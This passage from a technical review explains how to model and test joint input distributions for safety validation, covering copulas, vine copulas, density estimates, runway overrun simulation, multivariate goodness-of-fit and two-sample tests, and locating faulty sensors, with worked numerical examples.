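The researchers conclude that the suite is highly representative, with a mismatch below 0.5%. However, the distance doubles each time the strength doubles, so it would be almost zero without the prior. This is what happens if the "observed" records are the suite's own 1,600 scenarios. The estimate is then a copy of the suite with a slight pull towards the prior, which has a weight of at most 20/1,620, or 1.2%. Applying the published weights to the network gives a distance of about 0.11 between the suite and the prior, so the oversampling did change the distribution considerably. (A pull of 1.2% over that distance is only 0.0013, so some other detail of the calculation must differ too.)

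The example therefore illustrates the method but does not test it. A test would need operational records that were not used to build the suite. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that a suite and its target often come from the same limited data, so gaps they share can go unnoticed.

They also make a small error in finding the range of distances. They calculate the distance only at the lowest and highest prior strengths, which can miss the smallest distance. Suppose a suite has 50% snow, 100 operational records have 40%, and the prior mean is 60%. At strengths of 50 and 200 the distance is 0.033, but at a strength of 100 the estimate is exactly 50% and the distance is zero. The upper bound, which matters more for safety, is correct because the largest distance always occurs at the lowest or highest strength.

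### Copulas

Tables require bins, which discard information about continuous inputs such as speed. Copulas avoid this by separating the marginal distributions from the dependence. Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution can be written as

*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*_d) = *C*(*F*₁(*x*₁), …, *F*_d(*x*_d)).

Here *F* is the probability that every input is at or below its stated value, and *F*₁ to *F*_d are the corresponding probabilities for each input alone. The function *C*, called the copula, is a joint distribution of inputs that are each uniform between 0 and 1. If the marginals are continuous, *C* is unique.

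If the distributions have densities, the joint density is the product of the marginal densities and a copula density *c*, which equals 1 everywhere when the inputs are independent. Checking each input separately tests the marginal densities but not *c*.

A Gaussian copula takes its dependence from a joint normal distribution, whatever the shapes of the marginals. The example below shows how to fit this copula to two inputs, using invented data for five landings: the aircraft's speed above its target and the distance from the start of the runway to the touchdown point.

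| Excess speed (knots) | Touchdown distance (m) | Speed score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 450 | −0.43 | 0 |
| 4 | 410 | 0 | −0.43 |
| 7 | 700 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 560 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

1. Rank the values of each input from 1 to 5 and divide by 6, one more than the number of records. The fastest landing gets 5/6.
2. Convert each result into a normal score, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. For 5/6 this is 0.97.
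3. Calculate the correlation between the two columns of scores. The products of the paired scores add up to 1.77 and the squares in each column add up to 2.24, so the correlation *ρ* is 1.77/2.24, or 0.79.

To simulate a landing, draw two independent standard normal numbers, for example 1.0 and −0.5. The first is the speed score. The distance score is 0.79 × 1.0 + √(1 − 0.79²) × (−0.5), or 0.48. These scores correspond to the 84th percentile of excess speed and the 69th percentile of touchdown distance, and the marginal distributions convert the percentiles back into knots and metres. (Five landings are of course far too few for a real estimate.)

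A Gaussian copula has one correlation for each pair of inputs, so *d* inputs need *d*(*d* − 1)/2 correlations in addition to the marginals. Five inputs need ten. The correlations also have to be consistent with each other. For instance, three inputs cannot all have a correlation of −0.9 with one another, because when the first is high, the other two both tend to be low, which makes them positively correlated with each other.

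### Tail dependence

Two copulas can have the same overall strength of relationship between inputs but differ in how they relate extreme values. Kendall's τ is a common measure of overall strength. For two records chosen at random, τ is the probability that they are in the same order on both inputs minus the probability that they are in opposite orders. In the landing data, eight of the ten pairs of records are in the same order and two are in opposite orders, so τ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

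Tail dependence measures how often one input is extreme when the other is. In the upper tail, it is the probability that one input exceeds its *q*th quantile given that the other exceeds its own, in the limit as *q* approaches 1. The table compares a Gaussian copula with a Gumbel copula, which links high values especially strongly. Both have a τ of 0.5.

| One input is in its highest | Chance that the other is too, Gaussian | Chance that the other is too, Gumbel |
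|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 59% |
| Limit | 0% | 59% |

The Gaussian copula has zero tail dependence at any correlation below 1. An engineer who fits one to data from a Gumbel copula will therefore underestimate how often both inputs are extreme, by a factor of about three and a half at the 0.1% level, and cannot detect this error from the overall correlation.

Benoumechiara and colleagues show that the choice of copula affects the results even when the marginals and Kendall's τ stay the same. They simulated a river beside a dike and made the riverbed's friction coefficient depend on the maximum annual flow. Copulas with strong tail dependence gave smaller safety margins than the Gaussian copula, although the difference was slight and the river stayed below the dike at the quantile they studied. In a second, purely mathematical example, the Gaussian copula gave the worst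 result, so a copula with strong tail dependence is not always the cautious choice.

### Vine copulas

Most alternatives to the Gaussian copula were designed for two inputs, and their extensions to more inputs are rigid. An Archimedean copula, for example, usually has one parameter for the dependence among all the inputs. A vine copula instead builds a joint distribution from many two-input copulas, each with its own type and strength. For three inputs, one version is

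*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₁ *f*₂ *f*₃ × *c*₁₂ × *c*₂₃ × *c*₁₃|₂.

The first three factors are the marginal densities. The copula densities *c*₁₂ and *c*₂₃ describe the dependence between input 2 and inputs 1 and 3, respectively. The last factor, *c*₁₃|₂, describes the dependence that remains between inputs 1 and 3 once input 2 is known.

Suppose all three copulas are Gaussian, input 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others, and inputs 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.7. Most of the correlation between inputs 1 and 3 comes from input 2, which alone would produce 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Once input 2 is known, the remaining correlation between inputs 1 and 3 is (0.70 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.17.

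Each level of the vine is called a tree. With *d* inputs, the first tree has *d* − 1 pairs. The second has *d* − 2, each conditioned on one other input, and so on. The total is *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pair copulas, which is 10 for five inputs and 66 for twelve.

A common way to fit a vine goes as follows.

1. Replace each value with its percentile, as for the Gaussian copula.
2. Link the inputs in a first tree that uses the most strongly dependent pairs.
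3. Fit several types of copula to each linked pair and keep the one with the best score, usually a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.
4. Use these copulas to calculate each input's percentile given its neighbour, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the results for the next tree.

Five inputs can be arranged in 480 possible vines, and the choice of the first tree affects everything after it. A fitted vine is not evidence that the inputs are dependent. *Nonparametric estimation of simplified vine copula models* (2017), a simulation study, generated random vines by running a standard selection algorithm on samples of independent inputs, and the algorithm returned a vine each time.

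Truncation simplifies a vine by assuming independence in all trees after a certain level. With twelve inputs, keeping only the first two trees reduces the number of pair copulas from 66 to 21. In the three-input example, keeping only the first tree changes the correlation between inputs 1 and 3 from 0.70 to 0.64, which may be acceptable. The error is larger if inputs far apart in the vine have a direct physical link.

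Most vines also rely on the simplifying assumption that the copula between two inputs stays the same whatever the values of the known inputs. The generators and warning light break this assumption. When the right generator is off, the light is on exactly when the left one is running, but when the right generator is running, the light is on exactly when the left one is off. A single copula for both cases averages a perfect positive relationship with a perfect negative one, which gives no relationship. The same happens with three continuous inputs that are each symmetric around zero, if each pair is independent but the product of all three is always positive. A simplified vine can therefore miss the same kind of invalid combination that checks of pairs miss, even though its later trees involve three or more inputs.

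Unordered categories, such as rain, fog and hail, are also difficult to model because percentiles require an order. The simulation software that Sarti (2026) presents in *lepidoptera* does not fit a vine to them by default. A user can impose an arbitrary order, but the software then issues a warning. Sarti demonstrates the vine method on 400 invented patients. The rank correlation between age and burden of other illnesses was −0.31 in these patients and −0.29 in the simulated ones. This is a reasonable basic check, but it involves only one pair of inputs and doesn't examine the extremes.

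### Kernel density estimates and normalizing flows

Kernel density estimation doesn't require choosing a type of copula. It places a small hump of probability, the kernel, on each of the *n* records and averages them:

*f*(**x**) = (1/*n*) × [*K*(**x** − **x**₁) + … + *K*(**x** − **x**ₙ)].

The main choice is the width of the kernel. If it is too narrow, the estimate mostly reproduces the individual records, and if it is too wide, separate conditions blur together. Even if there is only one width to choose per input, the amount of data needed grows rapidly as inputs are added. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe earlier work in which de Gelder and colleagues used singular value decomposition before applying a kernel estimate. The decomposition can summarise many related driving parameters in a few combined ones.

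Kernels can spread probability past physical limits. If a record lies exactly on a straight limit, such as five devices drawing the full capacity of their shared supply, half of a symmetric kernel's probability falls on the impossible side. A kernel with a finite width gives zero probability to conditions far from every record, but those conditions may be impossible or just missing from the data.

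A normalizing flow uses a neural network to learn a reversible transformation *g* that turns the data into independent normal variables. The density of a record is the normal density at *g*(**x**), multiplied by a factor for how much *g* stretches or compresses space there. Running the transformation backwards generates new records. Flows can represent complicated dependence among many inputs, but they may have thousands or millions of parameters, and engineers cannot easily read a physical rule from them. The transformation is also continuous, so it cannot split a normal distribution into separate pieces. If the valid conditions form two separate groups, a flow leaves a thin bridge of probability between them.

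### Improbable and impossible combinations

A model has full support if it gives some probability to every region within the ranges of its inputs. Most vines and ordinary flows have full support, as do Gaussian copulas unless some inputs determine others exactly. More data can lower the probability that such a model gives to an invalid combination, but can't reduce it to zero.

If all valid conditions for the two devices that share an electrical supply are equally likely, a simulator that has the right marginals but treats the devices as independent produces records that exceed the supply's capacity one time in six. The true Kendall's τ is −1/3, which a Gaussian copula matches with a correlation of −0.5. A simulator that uses this copula with the right marginals still produces about one invalid record in twelve (8.4%). This error would remain even with unlimited data, because it comes from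 the shape of the copula.

Known physical rules therefore have to be added separately. The simplest way is to discard simulated records that break a rule, such as a limit on how fast an aircraft can turn. But this changes the marginals, because the discarded records all have a high total draw, which leaves too few large draws among the remaining records. The model then needs refitting with the rule in place.

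Where possible, it is better to choose inputs that cannot break the rule. An engineer can model the second device's draw as a share of the capacity that the first device leaves. In this example, the share is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the first draw. Separate distributions for the first draw and the share then reproduce the joint distribution exactly, and no record can exceed the capacity.

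Adding a wrong rule removes real conditions from the model. For example, snow can still be as common as rain at 4.5 °C in dry air, so a rule of "no snow above 3 °C", which ignores humidity, would turn a common condition into a structural zero.

### Runway overruns

A fitted dependence model can change a safety estimate even if no input goes outside its normal range. A slightly fast approach or a slightly stronger tailwind is usually harmless alone, but runway overruns tend to result from several such deviations together. *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation* (Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability of an overrun from twelve factors, including landing mass, headwind, touchdown point and the delay before braking. A physical model converts these factors into the stop margin, which is the length of runway left when the aircraft stops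 and is negative in an overrun.

Overruns are too rare to count in ordinary simulation. If the probability is one in a million, 10,000 simulated landings contain an overrun only about 1% of the time. Subset simulation reaches such events in stages. It runs 10,000 landings, keeps the 10% with the smallest stop margins, generates 10,000 new landings near those, and repeats until some of the landings overrun. Each stage multiplies the probability by about 0.1, so reaching a one-in-a-million event takes about six stages.

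The standard method generates new landings from independent normal inputs. To include dependence, the researchers fitted a vine copula to the airline's recorded flights and added two conversions to each stage. The first, the Rosenblatt transformation, removes the dependence by replacing each factor with its percentile given the factors before it. After the method varies these independent values, the second conversion restores the dependence, and the physical model calculates the new stop margins.

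For landings on a dry runway with the second-highest flap setting, the estimated probability of an overrun was around one in a million. Both the estimates and their variation between repeated runs were higher with the vine copula than without it. On a wet runway with full flaps, simulations with the vine copula reached an overrun in seven stages instead of eight. Both versions used the same marginal distributions, so the difference came from the dependence between variables.

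Because the true probability is unknown, Höhndorf and colleagues could not tell whether the vine improved the estimate. They consider its result more realistic because unusual values of different factors often occur together, and they note that a higher estimate errs on the safe side. These are reasons to use the vine for this airline, but they don't show that including dependence is always the cautious choice.

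### When dependence makes a system safer

*A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) gives an example in the other direction. The researchers simulated a dome under uncertain loads, counting a displacement of 11 mm or more as failure. They changed only the copula and kept the marginal distributions the same.

| Dependence between the loads | Estimated failure probability |
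|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% |
| Gaussian copula | 0.025% |
| True vine copula | 0.0025% |
| Vine copula fitted to data | 0.0025% |

Assuming independence overestimated the failure probability by a factor of more than 300. The loads were more symmetric under the vine copula, which spread the force more evenly through the dome. The Gaussian copula captured part of this effect, but its estimate was still ten times too high.

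This is stronger evidence than the runway study that a vine can recover the right answer, because the researchers chose the true distribution and so knew what it was. But that distribution was also a vine, which favors the method. Neither study shows how well a vine performs when the real dependence violates the simplifying assumption.

### Searching for the worst dependence

Both studies had joint data or a known joint distribution. If engineers measured each input in a separate experiment, they can't fit the dependence between inputs from the data. Benoumechiara and colleagues instead search for the dependence that gives the worst result, which lowered the 1% quantile for their industrial component to about 1.1.

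The number of possible combinations makes this difficult. Trying only three dependence strengths for each of the component's 13 unknown pairs would require 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, models. Simulating 20,000 accidents with each model would take about 32 billion runs.

The researchers therefore used a greedy search. It starts by treating the unknown pairs as independent, tries making each one dependent, and keeps the pair that worsens the result most. It repeats this with the remaining pairs until the result stops getting worse or the computing budget runs out. For the component, this search needed only four additional dependent pairs to reach 1.1, while a grid of 1,000 dependence models reached 1.2. In an invented example with ten inputs and 45 pairs, none of the 6,000 models in a grid gave a result as bad as independence, but the greedy search found one worse than independence at its first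 step.

A greedy search can miss a harmful combination of pairs if no single pair in it looks harmful. The component study also used Gaussian copulas for the 13 unknown pairs, and these copulas have no tail dependence. Of the two pairs whose dependence the engineers knew, one was independent and the other followed a Gumbel copula with a tail dependence of about 0.64. If any of the unknown pairs also have tail dependence, the search did not account for it.

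## How tests of a joint distribution work

Goodness-of-fit tests and two-sample tests are both routine for one input, but *On goodness-of-fit tests for arbitrary multivariate models* (2022) notes that ready-made tests for any proposed distribution exist only for one input. In *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, Rolke (2026) compares many tests for several inputs and provides them in two R packages. MDgof tests a sample against a stated distribution, and MD2sample compares two samples.

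### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for one input compares the share of records at or below each value *x* with the probability of a value at or below *x* under the target distribution. The test statistic *D* is the largest difference between the two. With 100 records drawn from the target distribution, *D* exceeds 0.134 only 5% of the time.

This threshold is the same for every continuous target. Replacing each value with its percentile under the target turns the target into a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, without changing the order of the records or the gaps. One table of thresholds therefore works for altitude, temperature and speed.

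Records with several inputs have no single natural order. *A new class of binning free, multivariate goodness-of-fit tests* points out that if records are sorted by one input and then another, their order depends on which input comes first. With two inputs, "at or below" is also only one of four possible directions. *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (Harrison, Sutton and colleagues, 2014) describes a workaround by Peacock, who divided the plane around each record into four quadrants and took the largest difference between data and target in any of them. With ten inputs, each record has 1,024 such regions.

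Finding the largest gap is also harder. With one input it always occurs at a record, but with *d* inputs it can occur at any combination of the records' coordinates. Rolke counts *n*ᵈ such points for *n* records, which is 10 billion for 100 records and five inputs. MDgof checks only the records, which loses some power.

The null distribution, which describes how *D* varies when the data do come from the target, now depends on the target too. If two inputs always rise and fall together, the records lie along a curve and the problem is much like one with a single input. If the inputs are independent, chance has more places to produce a large gap. A team can handle this by simulation:

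1. Calculate the statistic for the real data.
2. Draw 999 data sets of the same size from the target and calculate the statistic for each.
3. Count the simulated values that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

If the team fitted the target distribution to the data it is testing, it has to refit the target to each simulated data set. Otherwise the real data will look closer to the target than they should.

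Harrison and colleagues avoid simulation by converting each record into a single number, the probability that the target gives to all points with a higher density than that record. These numbers are uniform if the data come from the target, so the ordinary one-input test applies. But the conversion discards information. Suppose the target has two independent standard normal inputs, and a faulty simulator gets the distribution of their magnitudes right but always gives them the same sign. Each marginal is correct. Density here depends only on distance from the centre, and the distribution of those distances is also correct. The simulator therefore passes the test, even though it never produces a record with one input positive and the other negative.

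### A chi-squared test on joint cells

The chi-squared test counts records in cells, so the values don't need an order. Suppose a data set of 200 wet hours has the right marginals for the town in the first weather table, but pairs temperature and precipitation type almost at random.

| Cell | Expected count | Count in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, below 0 °C | 40 | 13 |
| Snow, 0 to 10 °C | 20 | 14 |
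| Snow, above 10 °C | 0 | 33 |
| Rain, below 0 °C | 2 | 29 |
| Rain, 0 to 10 °C | 28 | 34 |
| Rain, above 10 °C | 110 | 77 |

The data contain 60 snowy hours and 140 rainy ones, exactly as expected, and the counts in the three temperature bands also match the expected counts. A separate chi-squared test on each input therefore gives a statistic of zero.

The joint test applies the same formula to the six cells, but the formula is undefined for warm snow because it divides by the expected count, which is zero there. That cell needs no test, since no record in it could have come from the target distribution.

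The usual p-values are also unreliable when expected counts are small, so Rolke merges neighbouring cells until each has an expected count of at least 5. Merging rain below freezing with rain at 0 to 10 °C, and warm snow with snow at 0 to 10 °C, leaves four cells. The statistic is 18.2 + 36.5 + 36.3 + 9.9, about 101. With four cells there are three degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 7.8, so the test decisively rejects the data.

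However, merging cells can hide an invalid combination. If only one record had reported warm snow, it would have added one to the count in its merged cell and barely changed the statistic. A team should therefore look for impossible records before merging cells.

For continuous inputs, the team also has to choose the bins. Rolke recommends a small grid, such as five equal-probability bins per input, because fewer bins usually give more power. But a wide bin can contain both valid and invalid conditions. For instance, the 0 to 10 °C band puts snow at 1 °C in the same cell as snow at 9 °C. Even a small grid becomes impractical as inputs are added. Five inputs with five bins each give 3,125 cells, so averaging five records per cell requires 15,625 records.

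The test also works for two samples. The expected count for each data set in a cell is the combined count there, multiplied by that data set's share of all the records. (Rolke's paper prints this share upside down.)

### The Rosenblatt transform

The Rosenblatt transform gives several inputs the property that makes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test simple. It converts each record into percentiles, one input at a time:

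*U*₁ = *F*(*x*₁), *U*₂ = *F*(*x*₂ | *x*₁), …, *U*_d = *F*(*x*_d | *x*₁, …, *x*_d₋₁).

Here *F*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) is the probability, under the target, that the second input is at or below *x*₂ when the first equals *x*₁. If the target is correct, *U*₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of *x*₁, so it is independent of *U*₁. The same argument applies to each later input, so all the percentiles are uniform and independent.

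*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example that could describe two altimeters with standardised readings and a correlation of 0.9. The first reads 2, which is at the 97.7th percentile, so *U*₁ is 0.977. Given that reading, the second should read about 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. It reads 0, which is 4.13 standard deviations too low, so *U*₂ is 0.000018.

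Starting with the second altimeter gives 0.5 and 0.999998 instead. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 21.05 in both orders, but the unusual combination produces a very low percentile in one order and a very high percentile in the other. A test that checks only for low percentiles would miss the problem when the second altimeter comes first.

Trying several orders and reporting the smallest p-value causes too many false alarms. Pournaderi converts the result from each random order into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the target is correct. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other, so the test can reject the target at the 5% level when that average is 20 or more. The method tests one record at a time, so it is better suited to monitoring during operation than to checking a whole data set.

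For a whole data set, the team has to test whether the transformed records fill the unit square or cube evenly. Checking the percentiles one at a time can miss errors in how the inputs vary together. For example, if the inputs are independent in the target, the transform replaces each input with its own percentile. Data with the right marginals but the wrong dependence then give percentiles that are each uniform but not independent. The team can detect this with a chi-squared test on equal cells or with Ripley's K, which counts the records within a distance *r* of each record and compares the result with the area π*r*².

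The transform requires conditional distributions. Bayesian networks and vine copulas provide them directly, but Rolke found that calculating them numerically from a general joint distribution is feasible only for two inputs. For categories, *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics* (2025) describes a randomized version. In the town, 95% of wet hours below freezing are snowy, so each of those snowy hours gets a random number between 0 and 0.95, and each rainy one gets a random number between 0.95 and 1.

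### Energy distance

Energy distance compares two samples without bins or a target. Let *Z* and *Z*′ be independent records from one distribution, and *W* and *W*′ independent records from the other. Then

energy distance = 2 E‖*Z* − *W*‖ − E‖*Z* − *Z*′‖ − E‖*W* − *W*′‖,

where E means the average and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If the distributions are the same, records are as far from the other sample as from their own on average, and the result is zero. Otherwise it is positive, provided the average distances are finite. Since the result depends on units, engineers need to put inputs such as feet and degrees on comparable scales first.

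In this example, each sample contains four hours. Temperature is coded as 0 for cold and 1 for warm, and precipitation as 0 for snow and 1 for dry.

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | (0, 0) cold, snow | (0, 1) cold, dry |
| Hour 2 | (0, 0) cold, snow | (0, 1) cold, dry |
| Hour 3 | (1, 1) warm, dry | (1, 0) warm, snow |
| Hour 4 | (1, 1) warm, dry | (1, 0) warm, snow |

Each sample contains four hours, of which two are cold and two warm, and two are snowy and two dry. There are 16 ways to pair an hour from one sample with an hour from the other. On temperature alone, half of these pairs have a distance of 0 and half have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.5. The average within each sample is also 0.5, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The calculation for precipitation is identical. Any other comparison of one variable at a time also gives no difference,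 because each variable has the same values in both samples.

When both inputs are considered together, every hour in A differs from every hour in B on exactly one input, so all 16 distances between A and B are 1. Within A, eight of the 16 comparisons (including each hour with itself) have a distance of 0 and the other eight have a distance of √2, for an average of 0.707. The average within B is the same. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 1 − 0.707 − 0.707 = 0.586.

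With city-block distance, the energy distance cannot detect a difference in dependence when the marginals match. City-block distance adds up the differences on each input, so the energy distance is always the sum of the separate energy distances for each input. For the two samples here, the average distance is 1 both between them and within each, so the energy distance is zero.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

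Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a measure of similarity, called a kernel, instead of a distance. Its square is

MMD² = E *k*(*Z*, *Z*′) + E *k*(*W*, *W*′) − 2 E *k*(*Z*, *W*).

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, *k*(**x**, **y**) = exp(−‖**x** − **y**‖² / (2*σ*²)), which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. In the example, with a width *σ* of 1, the average similarity is 0.684 within each sample and 0.607 between them, so MMD² is about 0.155.

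In *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) proved that energy distance is a special case of squared MMD, with a kernel built from the distances. A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a sum of separate kernels for each input is not, and it misses dependence between inputs just as city-block distance does. In *A Statistical Test for Joint Distributions Equivalence*, Solera and Palazzi (2016) multiply the separate kernels instead, so two records count as similar only if they match on every input. They acknowledge that their formula for the rejection threshold ignores dependence between the inputs, so a permutation test gives better p-values.

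Even a characteristic kernel can make dependence hard to detect if its width is wrong. The change in dependence above gave 0.155. If all the hours in one sample are cold and all those in the other are warm, with half of each snowy, the result is 0.63. The change in dependence therefore counts about a quarter as much as the change in temperature. With a width of 10, it counts only 1/400 as much, because a very wide kernel measures little except differences in the averages. A very narrow kernel also makes dependence hard to detect when inputs are continuous, because almost no two records count as similar.

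*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that doubling a kernel doubles MMD² without improving the test, so engineers should compare kernels by test power rather than by the size of MMD². MD2sample combines ten kernel widths in one test, so engineers don't have to guess the right one.

MMD and energy distance can also test data against a stated target distribution if the team simulates a second sample from it. Rolke recommends making the simulated sample larger than the real one, for example five times as large, and using a direct goodness-of-fit test where one is available.

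### Permutation p-values

The sample energy distance above is positive even when the samples differ only by chance, so a value of 0.586 does not by itself show that the distributions differ. A permutation test measures how unusual that value is by pooling the records and dividing them into new groups. There are 70 ways to divide the eight hours into two groups of four.

| How the first group is made up | Number of ways | Energy distance |
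|---|---|---|
| All the cold, all the warm, all the snowy or all the dry hours | 4 | 1.41 |
| Two hours of one combination, none of its opposite, one of each other combination | 16 | 0.71 |
| Sample A or sample B | 2 | 0.59 |
| Two hours of one combination, none of a combination that differs on one input, one of each other combination | 32 | 0.50 |
| One hour of each combination | 16 | 0 |

In 22 of the 70 cases, the distance is at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 22/70, or 0.31. The samples have opposite dependence, but eight hours are too few to rule out chance. No division of these hours could reach the 5% level, because the largest distance occurs in 4 of the 70 cases, which gives a p-value of 0.057. With 20 hours in each sample and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.0001.

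Listing every division soon becomes impractical, since 40 records already have 138 billion. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Calculate the statistic for the two real samples.
2. Pool the records, shuffle them, and divide them into groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the statistic for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *R* times.
5. Calculate *p* = (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one) / (*R* + 1).

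With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The procedure works for any statistic, and *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains why it controls false alarms at any sample size. If both samples come from the same distribution, the pooled records are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, so the real division is equivalent to a random one.

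Consecutive readings from a flight are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before. If a team shuffles individual readings, the test can find a significant difference between two ordinary flights. The team should shuffle whole flights instead, provided the flights are independent of each other.

Energy distance and MMD can also be slow to compute, because they compare every pair of records. Two samples of 10,000 records each have about 200 million pairs. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) reduces the computation with the Nyström method, which approximates the kernel using a small subset of the records.

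### Classifier two-sample tests

A team can also train a classifier to tell the two data sets apart. The team labels each record with the data set it came from, trains the classifier on half of the records, and tests it on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better on average than random guessing. For example, if the data sets are the same size, guessing would get at least 114 of 200 labels right only about 3% of the time. Shuffling the labels of the held-out records gives an exact p-value without retraining the classifier.

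The classifier has to be able to use combinations of inputs. In the example with four hours in each sample, a decision tree that splits on temperature and then on precipitation assigns every hour to the correct sample. An ordinary logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each input, gives every hour a 50% probability of coming from each sample.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, use the classifier to estimate how large the difference is. The classifier's odds that a record is operational, corrected for sample size, estimate how many times as common that record is in operation as in the training data. The average logarithm of this ratio over the held-out operational records estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method assumes that every combination in operation has some probability in the training data.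 If a combination has none, the true divergence is infinite, and the estimate mostly reflects how confident the classifier is. Shuffling the labels still gives a valid p-value in that case.

### Random projections

A projection turns several inputs into one by taking a weighted sum, so that one-input tests apply. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two joint distributions are identical if all their projections are. A projection test approximates this with a limited number of random directions:

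1. Put the inputs on comparable scales and draw a set of random weights.
2. Calculate the weighted sum for each record in both samples.
3. Calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between the two lists of sums.
4. Repeat for many sets of weights and take the average or the largest gap.
5. Find the p-value by shuffling the records, using the same weights each time.

In the example, weighting the inputs equally gives sums of 0, 0, 2 and 2 for sample A and 1, 1, 1 and 1 for sample B, and the gap between the samples is 0.5. Putting all the weight on one input is the same as checking that input separately, and the gap is zero.

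Projections can also detect dependence that no pair of inputs shows. For the generators and warning light, the sum of all three inputs is 0 or 2 when the light works properly, and 1 or 3 when it comes on only if the generators agree. But only some directions may reveal a difference, and a random direction is less likely to be close to one of them when there are many inputs.

### Finding the inputs at fault

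When a joint test rejects a data set, it does not show which inputs are responsible. Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the data. For example, reversing either the temperature labels or the precipitation labels in sample A would produce sample B.

*Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) introduced a way to locate the inputs at fault. In its example, an attacker takes over one sensor and replays its readings from an earlier day. That sensor's marginal distribution is still correct, but its readings no longer match those of the other sensors. The method therefore tests whether each input's distribution, given all the other inputs, is the same in both data sets.

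The method fits one joint density to each data set and calculates how steeply its logarithm changes as each input changes. This slope depends only on the input's conditional distribution given the other inputs, so a single calculation covers every input and is faster than fitting each conditional distribution separately. The score for an input is the average squared difference between its slopes in the two data sets. The method first tests whether any score is significant, dividing the 5% level by the number of inputs to limit false alarms, and then selects the input with the highest score.

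Suppose three altimeters have standardised normal readings with a correlation of 0.95 between each pair, and the third starts replaying old readings. Its score is about 335, and the other two score about 86 each. The healthy altimeters also score above zero because the third no longer helps predict their readings, so the method selects the highest score rather than every significant one. With only two altimeters, the scores would be equal and the method could not identify the faulty one.

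In simulations with 25 sensors, Kulinski and colleagues' method identified a replayed sensor in 96% of cases when its dependence on the others was strongest, but in only 13% when it was weakest. If several sensors are at fault, the user also has to decide how many to select. Natural changes over time can also cause false alarms. On household energy and gas recordings in their original order, the basic version of the method raised an alarm every time, whether or not a sensor had been replayed.

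In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on many pairs of data sets with known shifts. The network then locates shifted inputs in new data sets without retraining, so engineers don't have to fit a new density for every comparison. This makes routine checks easier, but engineers should first test the network on faults they deliberately add to their own data, including faults that leave the marginals unchanged.

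*Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) includes an MMD permutation test that compares the segments of a recording before and after a change. The test's false-alarm rate is exact if the records are independent. Consecutive readings from the same flight are not independent, so engineers cannot rely on that guarantee for them.

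## Theory and simulation of joint tests as inputs are added

The formulas for the chi-squared test, energy distance and MMD work for any number of inputs. But as a team adds inputs, it usually needs more records to detect the same difference, and for some kinds of difference the number needed grows exponentially.

### Empty cells

If every input has ten bins and all combinations are equally likely, a chi-squared test with an average of five records per cell requires the following numbers of records.

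| Inputs | Cells | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 50 billion |

Collecting 50 billion records at one per second would take nearly 1,600 years. Dependence between the inputs reduces the number of records needed, because the records then fall into fewer cells. But even if only 1% of the ten-input cells can occur, the team needs 500 million records.

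### Counting repeats

Other tests count how often two records fall in the same cell, so they can work even when most cells are empty. For example, suppose the target spreads evenly over 100,000 cells, but the data reach only half of them, and nobody knows which half. Two records are then twice as likely to share a cell as they would be if the data matched the target. Among 2,000 records there are about two million pairs, so about 40 pairs share a cell instead of the expected 20. This difference is clear even though 98% of the cells are empty.

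With only 100 records, there are about 5,000 pairs, and most data sets contain no repeats whether or not half the cells are missing. A data set without repeats is a list of different cells, and every such list is equally likely in both cases, so no test can use it to distinguish them. Onak notes in *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (2009) that this problem requires on the order of √*N* records, where *N* is the number of cells.

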